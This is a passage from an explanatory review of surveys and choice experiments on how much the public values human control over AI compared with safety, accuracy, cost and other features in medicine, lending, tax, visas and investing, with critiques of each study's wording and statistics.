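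Respondents first rated the importance of seven features of AI in four situations, including diagnosing patients and processing claims for unemployment benefit. Accuracy came first in all four, with averages from 1.49 to 1.61 on a scale from 1 (extremely important) to 5 (not at all important). Human contact averaged between 1.78 and 1.88, ahead of speed in every situation and far ahead of saving money.

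People in the panel then placed themselves on a five-point scale from "quicker, more convenient, more accurate" services to services with "more human contact and discretion". Of the panel, 52% leaned towards human contact and discretion, 20.3% leaned the other way and 27.7% chose the middle. The researchers wrote in their summary that 4 in 5 valued the human qualities more, but that figure is right only if it includes everyone who chose the middle.

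Even so, people who took a side preferred human contact and discretion by about five to two. This doesn't show that they would give up accuracy for those qualities, because the machine option combined accuracy, which respondents had rated above human contact, with speed, which they had rated below it. Someone willing to wait longer for a human might have refused to accept more wrong diagnoses. The researchers would have had to set human contact and discretion against accuracy alone to find out.

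"Discretion" at least comes close to human control, because a benefits officer who has it can depart from the rules in an unusual case. The same survey also described AI that would improve care but cause doctors to lose some of their skills, which 27% supported and 48.3% opposed. Doctors who can no longer diagnose without a machine would have trouble taking over from it, so the opposition may partly come from a wish to keep human control possible.

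### Adding costs and ranking dangers

Fathom, an American organisation that works on AI governance, tried to make it harder for respondents to simply agree with everything in its spring 2026 survey. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that the survey began by asking Americans to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI. Child safety came first, with 90% calling it very important, followed by accountability for harm, verifiable standards and maintaining human reasoning instead of replacing it.

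Human reasoning's place near the top suggests that many people want AI to leave room for human judgment. But human reasoning is not quite the same as human control, since a person could keep thinking for themselves while a bank's software decided on their loan without supervision.

Fathom then added a drawback to some principles, such as verifying AI systems "even if it slows innovation". Support hardly changed, with 86% still in favour of trust and verification and 87% in favour of accountability. Agreeing with a principle is harder when the question states a drawback than when it only asks for a rating, but respondents could accept every drawback and never had to give up one principle for another.

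Respondents had to make either/or choices only in the last part of the survey, and the closest results were about which people should have control. International coordination on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, beat full American control over the country's own AI by 49% to 41%. Shared decision-making beat leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. Someone who wants people to control AI could take either side of these questions, and none of the choices Fathom published sets human control against safety.

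For Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), 111 corporate leaders and 98 investors and analysts ranked five risks in autumn 2025, including losing control of AI. Loss of control was ranked first or second by 21% of the corporate leaders and 12% of the investors and analysts. About two thirds of each group put disinformation in their top two, and 49% of corporate leaders and 64% of investors and analysts put malicious use there.

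Someone who ranks loss of control low may still think people must stay in charge, for instance because they expect companies to keep control anyway. The investors all attended the same conference, so their answers are weak evidence about other investors.

The 2,052 members of the public in the same study ranked four of the five risks almost equally. On average, about 43% put each of the four in their top two, close to the 40% expected if everyone had ranked the five at random. Just Capital concludes that the public sees all the risks as equally concerning, but similar figures could also come from people who have no firm view or whose strong views cancel out.

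### What people ask for without a list

A list of values reminds people of some they might never have mentioned. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) avoided this in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* by analysing answers that 1,500 online workers in 75 countries had written in their own words. The workers had described in two to five sentences how an AI language model should always behave. The answers averaged 40 words, so people had to choose what to include.

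Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and 21% asked for protection from danger or threats. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified only one person's request as favouring autonomy, and three people asked for the opposite.

The classification probably hides some of the support for human control, which appears very low. The question was about how an AI system should behave, so a person who rejected autonomy may have been rejecting the machine's independence rather than human control. People also expressed a wish for control in other ways: about 5% wanted the AI to be obedient, and 18% objected to its influencing users. Many in the second group wanted it to "leave the decision to the human", while others were mainly worried about bias.

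The categories are uncertain, because two people who classified the same sample of answers reached only moderate agreement. People who write their answers in a few minutes also tend to give what comes to mind first, which may not be what they would give up the most to protect. For example, a user who has just caught a chatbot inventing a fact will probably ask for the truth, and may not think about who can switch the chatbot off.

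### The surveys side by side

The positions below are not on a common scale. Ranking eighth of 11 principles may be a better result than being picked by 67% of people in a survey where everyone had to pick five of eight, and a first choice doesn't show how close the second was.

| Survey | Method | Closest wording to human control | Its position | Position of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Top five of 12; paired conflicts | People have choices and control over their lives | One of eight values that averaged less than 31%; lost to safety in conflicts | In the top five for 76%; beat autonomy |
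| *AI Where It Matters* | Top five of eight | Steerability | 67% | Reliability and safety: 85% |
| Fernholz and colleagues | MaxDiff | A person controls whether the AI's decision takes effect | 8th of 11; between 4th and 10th depending on use | 1st of 11 |
| Mitic and colleagues | Paired conflicts in stories | The AI respects the user's choice | First for 19.2% | First for 32.6% |
| Han and colleagues | Paired comparisons of concerns | Students can choose whether and how to use the technology | In the top two of six | Not included; accuracy came 4th |
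| Just Capital, March 2026 | MaxDiff | Keeping humans in charge | In the top three | Preventing harm, deception and manipulation: also in the top three |
| *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* | Choice between two sets of qualities | More human contact and discretion | Preferred by 52% | Not included; accuracy, speed and convenience together: 20.3% |
| Fathom | Ratings, ratings with costs, either/or choices | Maintaining human reasoning | Near the top of 20 ratings | Child safety: first, at 90% |
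| Just Capital, autumn 2025 | Ranking of five risks | Loss of control | In the top two for 21% of corporate leaders and 12% of investors | No separate item; all five were safety risks |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Free text | Autonomy | One request for it, three against | Protection from danger: 21% |

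## Experiments in which people choose between AI systems

In a choice experiment, people choose between whole AI systems, each with some attractive features but not others, and researchers infer from the choices how much people value each feature. This is closer to what a bank's customers do than ranking values by name in a survey, because no lender offers safety or human control by itself.

### How choices reveal the weight of a feature

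Suppose the bank describes lending systems by three features: whether an outside laboratory has tested the system for errors, whether an officer can overrule it, and whether it answers within a minute. For each description, a computer sets every feature independently to yes or no, with equal odds. Customers see two descriptions side by side, choose one, and then do the same with new pairs.

Researchers can work out how much the officer matters to customers from their choices, without asking them. Suppose customers choose 56% of the systems that have an officer and 44% of those that don't. Because the features were set by coin tosses, systems with an officer are no more likely than the others to be tested or fast, so the officer must account for the difference of 12 percentage points. Researchers call this difference an average marginal component effect.

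Other researchers turn the choices into weights with a logit model. Each feature has a weight, and a system's value, *V*, is the sum of the weights of its features. The model puts the chance that someone chooses system A over system B at:

*P(A) = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))*

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If the two systems have equal value, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance is 52.5% if it is ahead by 0.1, 73% if it is ahead by 1, and 88% if it is ahead by 2. The chance never reaches 100%, which allows for inattention and for reasons the researchers did not measure. A computer then finds the weights that make people's choices as likely as possible.

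### Safety against autonomy in four countries

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran an experiment with 829 people recruited online in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined one of three situations, in which AI helped to diagnose and treat them, assessed their application for a bank loan, or taught them. They then made 11 choices, each between two systems, with each system advertised as following four of 11 ethical principles.

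Privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176), transparency (0.155) and trust (0.150). Non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, came fifth (0.144). Freedom and autonomy came ninth (0.049), ahead of only sustainability and solidarity. Solidarity is the model's zero point for the other weights.

Suppose two systems are alike except that one advertises non-maleficence where the other advertises freedom and autonomy. The model predicts that 52.4% of people would choose the safer one:

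*e^0.1438 ÷ (e^0.1438 + e^0.0489) = 1.155 ÷ (1.155 + 1.050) = 0.524*

People ranked safety above respect for autonomy, and a gap this large between the two weights would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the difference is small. Among 1,000 people, 524 would choose the safer system and 476 the one that respects autonomy.

All the differences in this experiment were modest. Participants would choose a system with the four most popular principles over one with the four least popular only about 64% of the time. The design may have contributed to this, because a description without non-maleficence left safety out rather than calling the system dangerous. Participants could therefore assume that any system a hospital or bank offered them would be reasonably safe.

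The wording also limits what the result shows about human control. The card for freedom and autonomy covered respect for free expression, active consent from users and protection from manipulation, but it did not mention a person who could override the system. The closest item was the possibility of appealing against the AI's decisions, which Carroll and colleagues put under justice and fairness, the second most popular principle. They also put being "predictable and reliable", which is part of safety in other surveys, under trust.

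Non-maleficence ranked less clearly above freedom and autonomy within individual countries. Using each country's own weights, the formula predicts that 57% of Australians and 54% of Germans would choose the safer system. For Americans, the published differences from the average imply the reverse order, with a weight of about 0.12 for freedom and autonomy and 0.09 for non-maleficence. Neither American weight differed significantly from the average, though, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Chinese participants gave both principles significantly less weight than average.

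The weights also depended on the setting. In medicine, the weight of non-maleficence rose by 0.150, roughly doubling. In lending, it fell by 0.093, and justice and fairness became the most important principle. Participants apparently worried most about injury from medical AI and discrimination from lending AI.

### One participant in twelve

Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups that tended to make similar choices. Applying the formula to each group shows where the overall preference for safety came from:

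| Group | Share of participants | Weight of non-maleficence | Weight of freedom and autonomy | Predicted to choose the safer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-centric | 13% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 49% |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | 0.18 | 0.13 | 51% |
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | 2.08 | 0.36 | 85% |

Nearly all of safety's lead came from the safety-conscious group, about one participant in twelve. The other groups were almost evenly split between the two systems. The average of 52.4% therefore reflects a strong preference among a few people rather than a slight one shared by most.

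Responsibility was the only principle that significantly affected the choices of the largest group, the 47% whom Carroll and colleagues call "ethically disengaged". On the card for that principle, developers would accept legal liability for malfunctions and a policy would support whistle-blowers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people trust institutions to supervise AI and don't want to study the details themselves. If so, they want a person or company to answer for the result, which is similar to the tracing condition.

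Random clicking could also explain this group, because it would produce weights near zero and the only attention check came before the choices began. Even responsibility had a weight of only 0.10 there, enough for it to be chosen over solidarity about 52.5% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that almost half the public wants accountability above all.

### A German experiment on machines without supervision

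In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked Germans to each rate eight versions of software for detecting tax fraud on a scale from 1 to 7. A green tick or a red cross showed whether a version had each of seven features. The analysis covers 1,099 people and leaves out another 104 who gave every version the same rating. Excluding them makes the features look somewhat more important than they were to the whole sample.

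Kieslich and colleagues estimated how much each ticked feature raised each person's rating. On average, a promise that the tax authority would take full responsibility for false accusations raised it by 0.80 points. Fairness, privacy and security raised it by 0.66 each, near-perfect accuracy by 0.64 and explanations by 0.57. Machine autonomy raised it least, by 0.32.

The description of machine autonomy began "No human supervision" and said that identifying suspicious cases would be the software's sole responsibility. A positive weight for this feature would then mean that people preferred unsupervised software, so these figures do not clearly show that Germans care half as much about human control as about security. The paper's appendix adds to the confusion, because its table of the eight versions labels the feature "Control", as though a tick meant that people were in control.

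A tick under "Control" must have meant that the software had no human supervision. Kieslich and colleagues identified a "Human in the Loop" group, 14% of the sample, who strongly opposed machine autonomy. This group gave an average rating of 3.1 to the four versions with a tick and 4.1 to the four with a cross, and people who want human supervision would not rate software lower for having it. Calculating the average weight from the same ticks also reproduces the published 0.32.

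Whether Germans really preferred unsupervised software is a different matter. One of the eight versions had all seven ticks, and it had a large effect on the result:

| Group | Share | All seven features, including no supervision | The other three versions with no supervision | The four versions with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the Loop | 14% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Ethically Concerned | 31% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
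| Safety Concerned | 15% | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Fairness Concerned | 15% | 6.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Indifferent | 24% | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The other seven versions each had exactly three ticks, so software could have the tick for "no human supervision" only in place of another attractive feature. Comparisons among these seven show that people valued the absence of supervision less than the other features, but not whether they liked or disliked it. The positive sign depends entirely on the version with seven ticks.

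That version may have scored well because it had all seven features. The Ethically Concerned group gave it 6.3 and everything else about 2, so they were clearly not adding up features one at a time. The statistical model assumes that people do, and it spreads any bonus for a complete set equally over the seven features. A bonus of about 1.3 points would be enough to produce the whole 0.32, even if the average German had no view about supervision.

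Some people may still have preferred unsupervised software. Kieslich and colleagues included the feature because they thought people might distrust tax officials, who can be biased or corrupt. The experiment can't show whether people chose it for that reason or because they were drawn to a system with seven green ticks.

The evidence about the Human in the Loop group, which made up 14% of participants, is firmer. For its members, no combination of security, accuracy and fairness made up for the lack of a human supervisor, and they gave their lowest rating to the version that had everything else. They tended to be older than the Ethically Concerned and Fairness Concerned groups, and they had less education and trusted AI less.

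The experiment also does not compare human control with safety in the usual sense, because "security" meant up-to-date protection against hackers. False accusations, the most likely harm from tax software, came under accuracy and responsibility.

### How much of the decision a person makes

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) varied human involvement more directly. In December 2019, about 2,000 people in Britain chose between systems for processing permits. Everyone considered work visas. Half also considered parking permits that a council issued under a fixed location-based policy, and the other half considered permits for people with particular needs or caring duties, where officials had wide discretion.

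In every system, an official processed the application, but the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. The table gives the change in a system's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
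| Appeal becomes possible | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Cost per application falls from £100 to £10 | +8 | +18 | +18 |

Accuracy mattered several times as much as the human share of the decision. For visas, improving accuracy to 99% was worth 10 points even when the starting point was 90% rather than 80%. Horvath and colleagues found little sign that human involvement made people more forgiving of inaccurate, secretive or expensive systems, though they had expected it to.

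Only the visa result for human involvement was statistically reliable. People who preferred dealing with officials in person to using an app favoured human involvement the most. They chose 47% of visa systems in which the algorithm made the whole decision, compared with 54% of those in which a person made three quarters of it. When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, a 25% human share was slightly more popular than none, but a larger share did not increase popularity further. People may want an official to apply a rule sensibly without wanting the official to decide who deserves a parking space.

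The appeals result complicates the claim that people in Britain cared little about human control. An appeal lets someone change a decision after the system has made it, and participants valued this two to twelve times as much as the larger human share of the work, depending on the permit. The descriptions did not say who would hear the appeal, but many participants probably imagined a person. They may have cared little about how officials and software divided the work, as long as someone could correct mistakes.

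The percentages were also hard to interpret. An official who makes 25% of a decision might handle one application in four, or might contribute a quarter of every applicant's score. Either reading leaves unclear whether the official can overrule the algorithm, which is what matters in a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

### A clinician in the room

An American experiment made the human presence easier to picture. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a worrying rash. A booth at a medical facility would photograph it, and an AI model would provide an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, who had approved it and what data its developers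 had trained it on.

| Change | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner, rather than worse | 19.1 |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
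| Training data represent the US population, rather than no information about the data | 11.9 |
| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the AI | 11.1 |
| The Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre, has certified it | 11.1 |
| The local hospital has certified it | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. This is true across the full range they tested, where improving the AI from worse than an ordinary doctor to better than a specialist added 32.5 points, compared with 18.4 for having a clinician present. But few hospitals would knowingly buy an AI that is worse than an ordinary doctor. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, improving it until it outperforms a specialist would add 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), which is less than the gain from having a clinician present.

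Any claim that one feature matters more than another in a choice experiment depends partly on the ranges researchers choose, because a wider range makes a feature look more important. Researchers can widen the range for accuracy by including very low levels, but a clinician can only be present or absent.

The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* emphasizes the clinician in its headline, but its text reports that accuracy outweighed everything else. It quotes Nicholson Price, a law professor who worked on the study, warning that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to supervise the AI at each visit. The participants had no reason to consider this, because their choices specified only that a clinician was "present during the visit", not that the clinician would check the diagnosis or could reject it. A patient might want a clinician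 there to take a second look at a rash, or just to have someone to talk to.

When participants explained their first choice in their own words, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician. Performance and human involvement were also similarly important in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment on a medical AI device. Information about oversight by a health professional multiplied the odds that people intended to use the device by 1.47. High rather than low performance multiplied the odds by 1.59, and regulatory approval multiplied them by 1.73. The margins of error overlap enough that the order of these three could be due to chance.

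Patients may see a clinician and a regulator's approval as two ways to make sure the AI is safe. If so, the clinician's 18.4 points partly measure how much patients value safety.

### A human instead of an algorithm

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, studied humans and algorithms that made decisions separately rather than together. About 9,000 Americans compared decision-makers who decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve bank loans. Some compared two humans, some two algorithms, and some a human with an algorithm. The descriptions gave three error rates: how often people who were released committed crimes or people who received loans defaulted, how often white people were wrongly jailed or refused loans, and how often members of minorities were.

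When people chose between a human and an algorithm, they chose the human slightly more often, by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 for loans. Better performance can't explain this preference, because the error rates for both came from the same range. But according to Bansak and Paulson, a majority would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if the algorithm's crime rate was at least eight percentage points lower.

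The preference for humans also depended on what people already believed. In the pretrial scenario, 40% of participants thought that humans were both fairer and more effective in the real world, and they chose the human 63% of the time. Another 33% thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Many participants may therefore have doubted the figures they were shown and relied on their own impressions of how well judges and software perform. If so, people who chose the human judge did so partly because they expected the judge to make fewer mistakes.

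Preferences also differed by political party. In the pretrial scenario, Republicans preferred the human by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. People who disagreed about who should decide still largely agreed about how to judge performance, giving most weight to the rate of crimes or defaults for either kind of decision-maker.

Bansak and Paulson also asked participants directly about their priorities, and the answers did not match their choices. In the pretrial scenario, 26% said that fairness between racial groups mattered most to them, and 20% named avoiding wrongful detention. But when they chose between decision-makers, the gap between the groups' error rates had the least influence. Participants may have named fairness because they felt they ought to. They may also have given the gap little weight because they had to work it out from two figures, although those who took longer over the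 survey gave it no more weight.

Participants in this experiment could not choose an algorithm with a judge who reviews its decisions, an arrangement that many courts and banks would consider. Anyone who wanted a human in the loop would have had to choose a human alone, so a preference for a human judge does not necessarily show a wish for human control over AI.

### Keeping the final say

In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), Schaap, Bosse and a colleague came closer to testing human control as the power to stop a decision. They ran three experiments, each with about 210 people, and asked participants whether they would rather use an algorithm or a human expert. The algorithm or expert could either act automatically or make a recommendation and wait for the participant's approval. The second option is a human-in-the-loop arrangement in which the person in the loop is also the person the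 decision affects.

In the first experiment, participants imagined investing 10% of their monthly income and chose between an expert and an algorithm as their adviser. Each adviser offered an expected return of either 3% or 21%. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Raising the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving participants the final say over the algorithm moved it only 0.5 points. The algorithm's return explained about 25% of the variation in answers, and control over the algorithm explained 1.4%.

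In the second experiment, participants received £1 of real money to invest. Those whose chosen adviser left them in control could press a button to buy or abort. The expected return again had a large effect, but control had no statistically significant effect.

Schaap and Bosse conclude that control is unimportant when real money is at stake, but the stakes were very small. The two returns on £1 differed by 18 pence, and participants could lose only money the researchers had just given them. A person who would hand over control of £1 to save a few seconds might behave differently with a pension. The returns on offer also favoured choosing money over control, since 21% is seven times 3%. Control might have mattered more if the advisers had offered 9% and 10%.

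The third experiment, on dating, produced a different result. The algorithm or the expert chose a romantic match, with an accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Greater accuracy from the algorithm moved preferences 1.3 points towards it, but giving participants the final say moved preferences by 1.7 points. If only one adviser let participants decide, they tended to choose that adviser, whether it was the human or the algorithm. If both advisers offered the same amount of control, participants slightly preferred the human.

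These participants gave up some accuracy to keep control of a decision. They may have thought that nobody else could say what makes a good match, whereas almost everyone agrees that more profit is better. Losing the choice of a partner also reduces human autonomy in a way that losing the choice of shares usually does not. None of the three experiments involved danger, so they show how people weigh control against profit or accuracy, but not against their own safety.

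### What hypothetical choices cannot show

Apart from the investment of £1, the participants' choices had no consequences for them. Privacy came first in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, but they point to the well-known problem that people who say they value privacy still use services that put it at risk. The same could be true of control. Patients who choose a visit with a clinician on a screen might accept the booth alone if seeing the clinician meant waiting three weeks. The opposite is also possible, since someone who accepts a fully automatic visa system in a survey may demand to speak to an official after being refused.

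Participants also had more information than real users do. They read that an algorithm was right 99% of the time, or that it outperformed specialists, and had no way to check. A bank's customers rarely see such a figure, and they may not believe it if they do. Giving participants these figures may have made human control look less useful than it is, because someone who accepts that the software is 99% accurate has little reason to want protection from its errors. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants that the accuracy was uncertain, or might fall over time, and seeing whether that half chose the human supervisor more often.

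The features on offer also limit the conclusions. None of these experiments included a power to shut down a whole system, which the most popular American poll questions about control describe. Participants mostly chose as patients, borrowers or investors, each thinking about a single decision.

Some of the evidence is also old for a technology that has changed quickly. Horvath and colleagues collected responses in 2019, and Kieslich and colleagues in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Researchers could repeat both experiments with AI agents that act on their own, and could make the choices cost something, as in experiments where people pay to keep control.

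## Explanations for the gap between support and ranking

Large majorities of Americans call human control over AI very important, yet people who have to choose usually put safety ahead of it. The rank of human control also varies widely between surveys, from eighth of 11 principles in the German MaxDiff survey to the top three in Just Capital's. At least seven explanations are plausible, and most could be true together, so we need evidence of how much each one contributes.

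### Ratings let everything score high

If the gap existed only because people can rate every goal highly, ratings and rankings would put the goals in the same order, with the ratings closer together.

A July 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a centrist American think tank, shows how this can happen. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that 89% supported protecting victims of scams and deepfakes and 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful AI models, a difference of 5 points. Strong support was 74% and 58%, respectively, a difference of 16 points. Combining mild and strong support made the two policies look almost equally popular.

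Rating scales therefore explain how 8 in 10 people can endorse human control without making it their top priority. They don't explain why control ranks below safety, because the same scale raises the scores of both. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, autonomy had the lowest average rating even before anyone had to choose between values. Just Capital's respondents had to choose, and they still put "keeping humans in charge" near the top.

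Researchers could settle how much the method matters by asking a random half of a sample to rate ten goals and the other half to complete a MaxDiff exercise with the same goals in the same words. If human control came second in the average ratings and eighth in the MaxDiff scores, the method would be changing the order. If it came eighth in both, the apparent gap between support and ranking would come from reporting the same opinions in two ways.

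### The questions concern different things

The American polls with the highest support for control asked about keeping AI as a whole under control, for example with an off switch. Most of the surveys in which control ranked low asked about something else, such as users' freedom to choose or a person's power over a single decision. Someone could strongly support an off switch and care little about these other kinds of control.

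Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions. The rankings fit this warning, since the broad phrase "keeping humans in charge" did much better than the German item about controlling whether a decision takes effect. But wording can't explain why the German item came fourth for police software and tenth for self-driving cars, because the survey used the same item throughout.

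*When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) tested one narrow kind of control, the ability to override a computer. The researchers asked Americans whether people or computers should decide in 18 situations, such as sentencing criminals. They told some participants that people could override the computer, and others that people could not. This made no significant difference in any of three rounds, even after the researchers added reminders. Each round had only about 100 participants, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, if people wanted the ability to override as much as they say they want human control, it should have made computers noticeably more acceptable.

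A better test would keep a MaxDiff list the same for everyone except the item about control. A quarter of the sample would see "an officer approves each decision", and the rest would see one of "applicants can ask for a person instead", "a regulator can shut the system down" or "humans stay in charge". If the regulator's power to shut the system down ranked as low as the officer's approval, differences in meaning would explain little of the gap.

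### People want control mainly because it makes AI safer

A patient who wants a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis may only want the diagnosis to be right. If a survey asks this patient to choose between safety and control, they would naturally choose safety, because they wanted control only as a way to get it. Philosophers disagree about whether control is valuable in itself, but economists can test whether people act as if it is. People who want control only for its results should refuse to pay for control that doesn't improve those results.

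Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of having the right to decide from the value of the decision's outcomes. Participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to a partner, and they set the terms on which they would hand it over. Later, they priced the possible payoffs from each option as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. Suppose someone keeps a decision that amounts to a lottery worth £10 to them, and will hand it over only for a lottery worth £12. The extra £2 measures how much they value the right to decide for its own sake. Most participants placed a positive value on that right.

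In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they cared only about money. They actually did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

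The 56.4% figure is based on participants' own estimates, so it already accounts for overconfidence, the obvious alternative explanation. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* instead compared participants with people who judged the odds accurately. It attributed some of the extra bets to overconfidence, but found that 34% of them could be explained only by a wish for control.

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that a majority valued making choices even when choosing brought no benefit, while a substantial minority preferred not to choose.

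### A little control over an algorithm

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

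An online experiment with 816 people varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Changing a forecast by 2 percentiles can correct little of an average error of 17.5. If participants had wanted control only to correct mistakes, far more of them should have chosen the model when they could change its forecasts by 10 percentiles rather than 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it. Participants also preferred being able to adjust forecasts from another, non-expert participant, so the preference was not specific to machines.

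In the experiment, participants who could adjust the model earned more because they were more likely to use it. Those who rejected the fixed model lost money on average, but they may have expected their own forecasts to be better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would sacrifice accuracy for control.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) compared AI with human agents in two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too few decisions to either kind of agent, even when they knew the agents performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a wish to keep making decisions themselves.

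Other experiments found little sign of that wish. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from TWI, a Swiss economics institute, reports that most people readily let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them if it aimed for the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer did so when the algorithm tried to match the choices they would have made themselves. In Schaap and Bosse's experiment with £1 of real money, keeping the final say had no detectable effect on which adviser people preferred. In half the versions of that experiment, both advisers offered the same return, so participants could have kept control without giving up any expected profit.

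These results are evidence against the idea that people value control only as a means to an end. Many people will pay to keep control, though not in every setting and usually only a modest amount. Someone willing to give up 10% of their expected earnings for control would keep it if it cost £8 out of £100, but hand it over if it cost £20. That person could value control for its own sake and still choose the safer system whenever the difference in safety was large.

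These experiments are also hard to apply to banks and hospitals, because the participants were paying for control over their own decisions. A loan officer's veto gives the applicant no such control, and in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments, participants were less willing to rely on another person than on any other agent. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people want to choose for themselves than that they want a professional to supervise the software.

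People may also keep doing a task themselves because they enjoy it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that decisions to delegate to AI depended partly on how much people valued taking part in an activity, apart from its outcome. Someone who likes planning holidays may refuse an AI agent's help, but that enjoyment gives them no reason to want a human officer at the bank.

To test the explanation, researchers could tell loan applicants, truthfully, that an officer's review doesn't change the number of errors, then show them a list of offers to give up the review for £1, £2, £5 and so on. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf used a similar menu of payments in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* to measure how strongly people resist handing control to an algorithm. Applicants who wanted the review only for accuracy should accept £1. A second test could offer applicants money to give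 up their own right to refuse the software's decision, which many people might price much higher.

### "Safety" may already include control

When people choose "safety" from a list, they may be thinking of protection from AI that nobody can stop. In that case, they would be choosing human control even though they picked "safety". This could happen even with people who value control for its own sake, because it depends only on what they take "safety" to cover.

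A wish for human control over AI can easily be counted as a concern about safety. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and its software sorted the conversations into 14 topics. One topic was "Human oversight and moral limits", but the software put loss of human control under "Safety and catastrophic risk", which 26% of people brought up. One man in that category said the danger was about "scale, intensity, and control". The software put another man, who mentioned a "potential loss of control", under misuse. The participants had volunteered to talk to an AI, so the percentages don't represent Britain.

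If safety leads because it is such a broad category, its lead should shrink when researchers divide it up. The evidence is mixed. Carroll and colleagues put reliability under a separate principle, and avoiding harm ranked fifth. The German survey separated protection against attacks from human safety, but the two still took the top two places.

The choices in Jakesch and colleagues' paired conflicts are harder to explain this way, because respondents who chose safety knew they were giving up some control. But that control was users' control over their own lives, so a respondent could have chosen safety and still thought of an off switch as part of safety.

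Researchers could test how much of safety's lead depends on where the phrase "people's ability to stop the system" appears. Half of the respondents would read it in the description of safety, and the other half would read it in the description of human control. Researchers would then compare each item's rank between the two groups.

### People doubt the humans who would be in control

"Human control" does not specify which human, so people have to imagine one. Someone who has had a loan refused by a prejudiced officer may not want that officer to make the final decision. People who imagine someone tired or biased have good reason to rank control below safety. The experiment with Italian and German professionals, whose own preferences about nationality affected their decisions, suggests such doubts are often justified.

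In Bansak and Paulson's pretrial experiment, however, participants who thought more highly of humans outnumbered those who thought more highly of algorithms. Doubts about human judges can therefore explain why some people care little about human control, but not why it ranks low on average.

Schaap and Bosse's participants had no general preference between human and algorithmic investment advisers. Some of the 81% who told Quinnipiac they wanted both AI and a human to read their scans may distrust a human working alone but welcome one as a second check.

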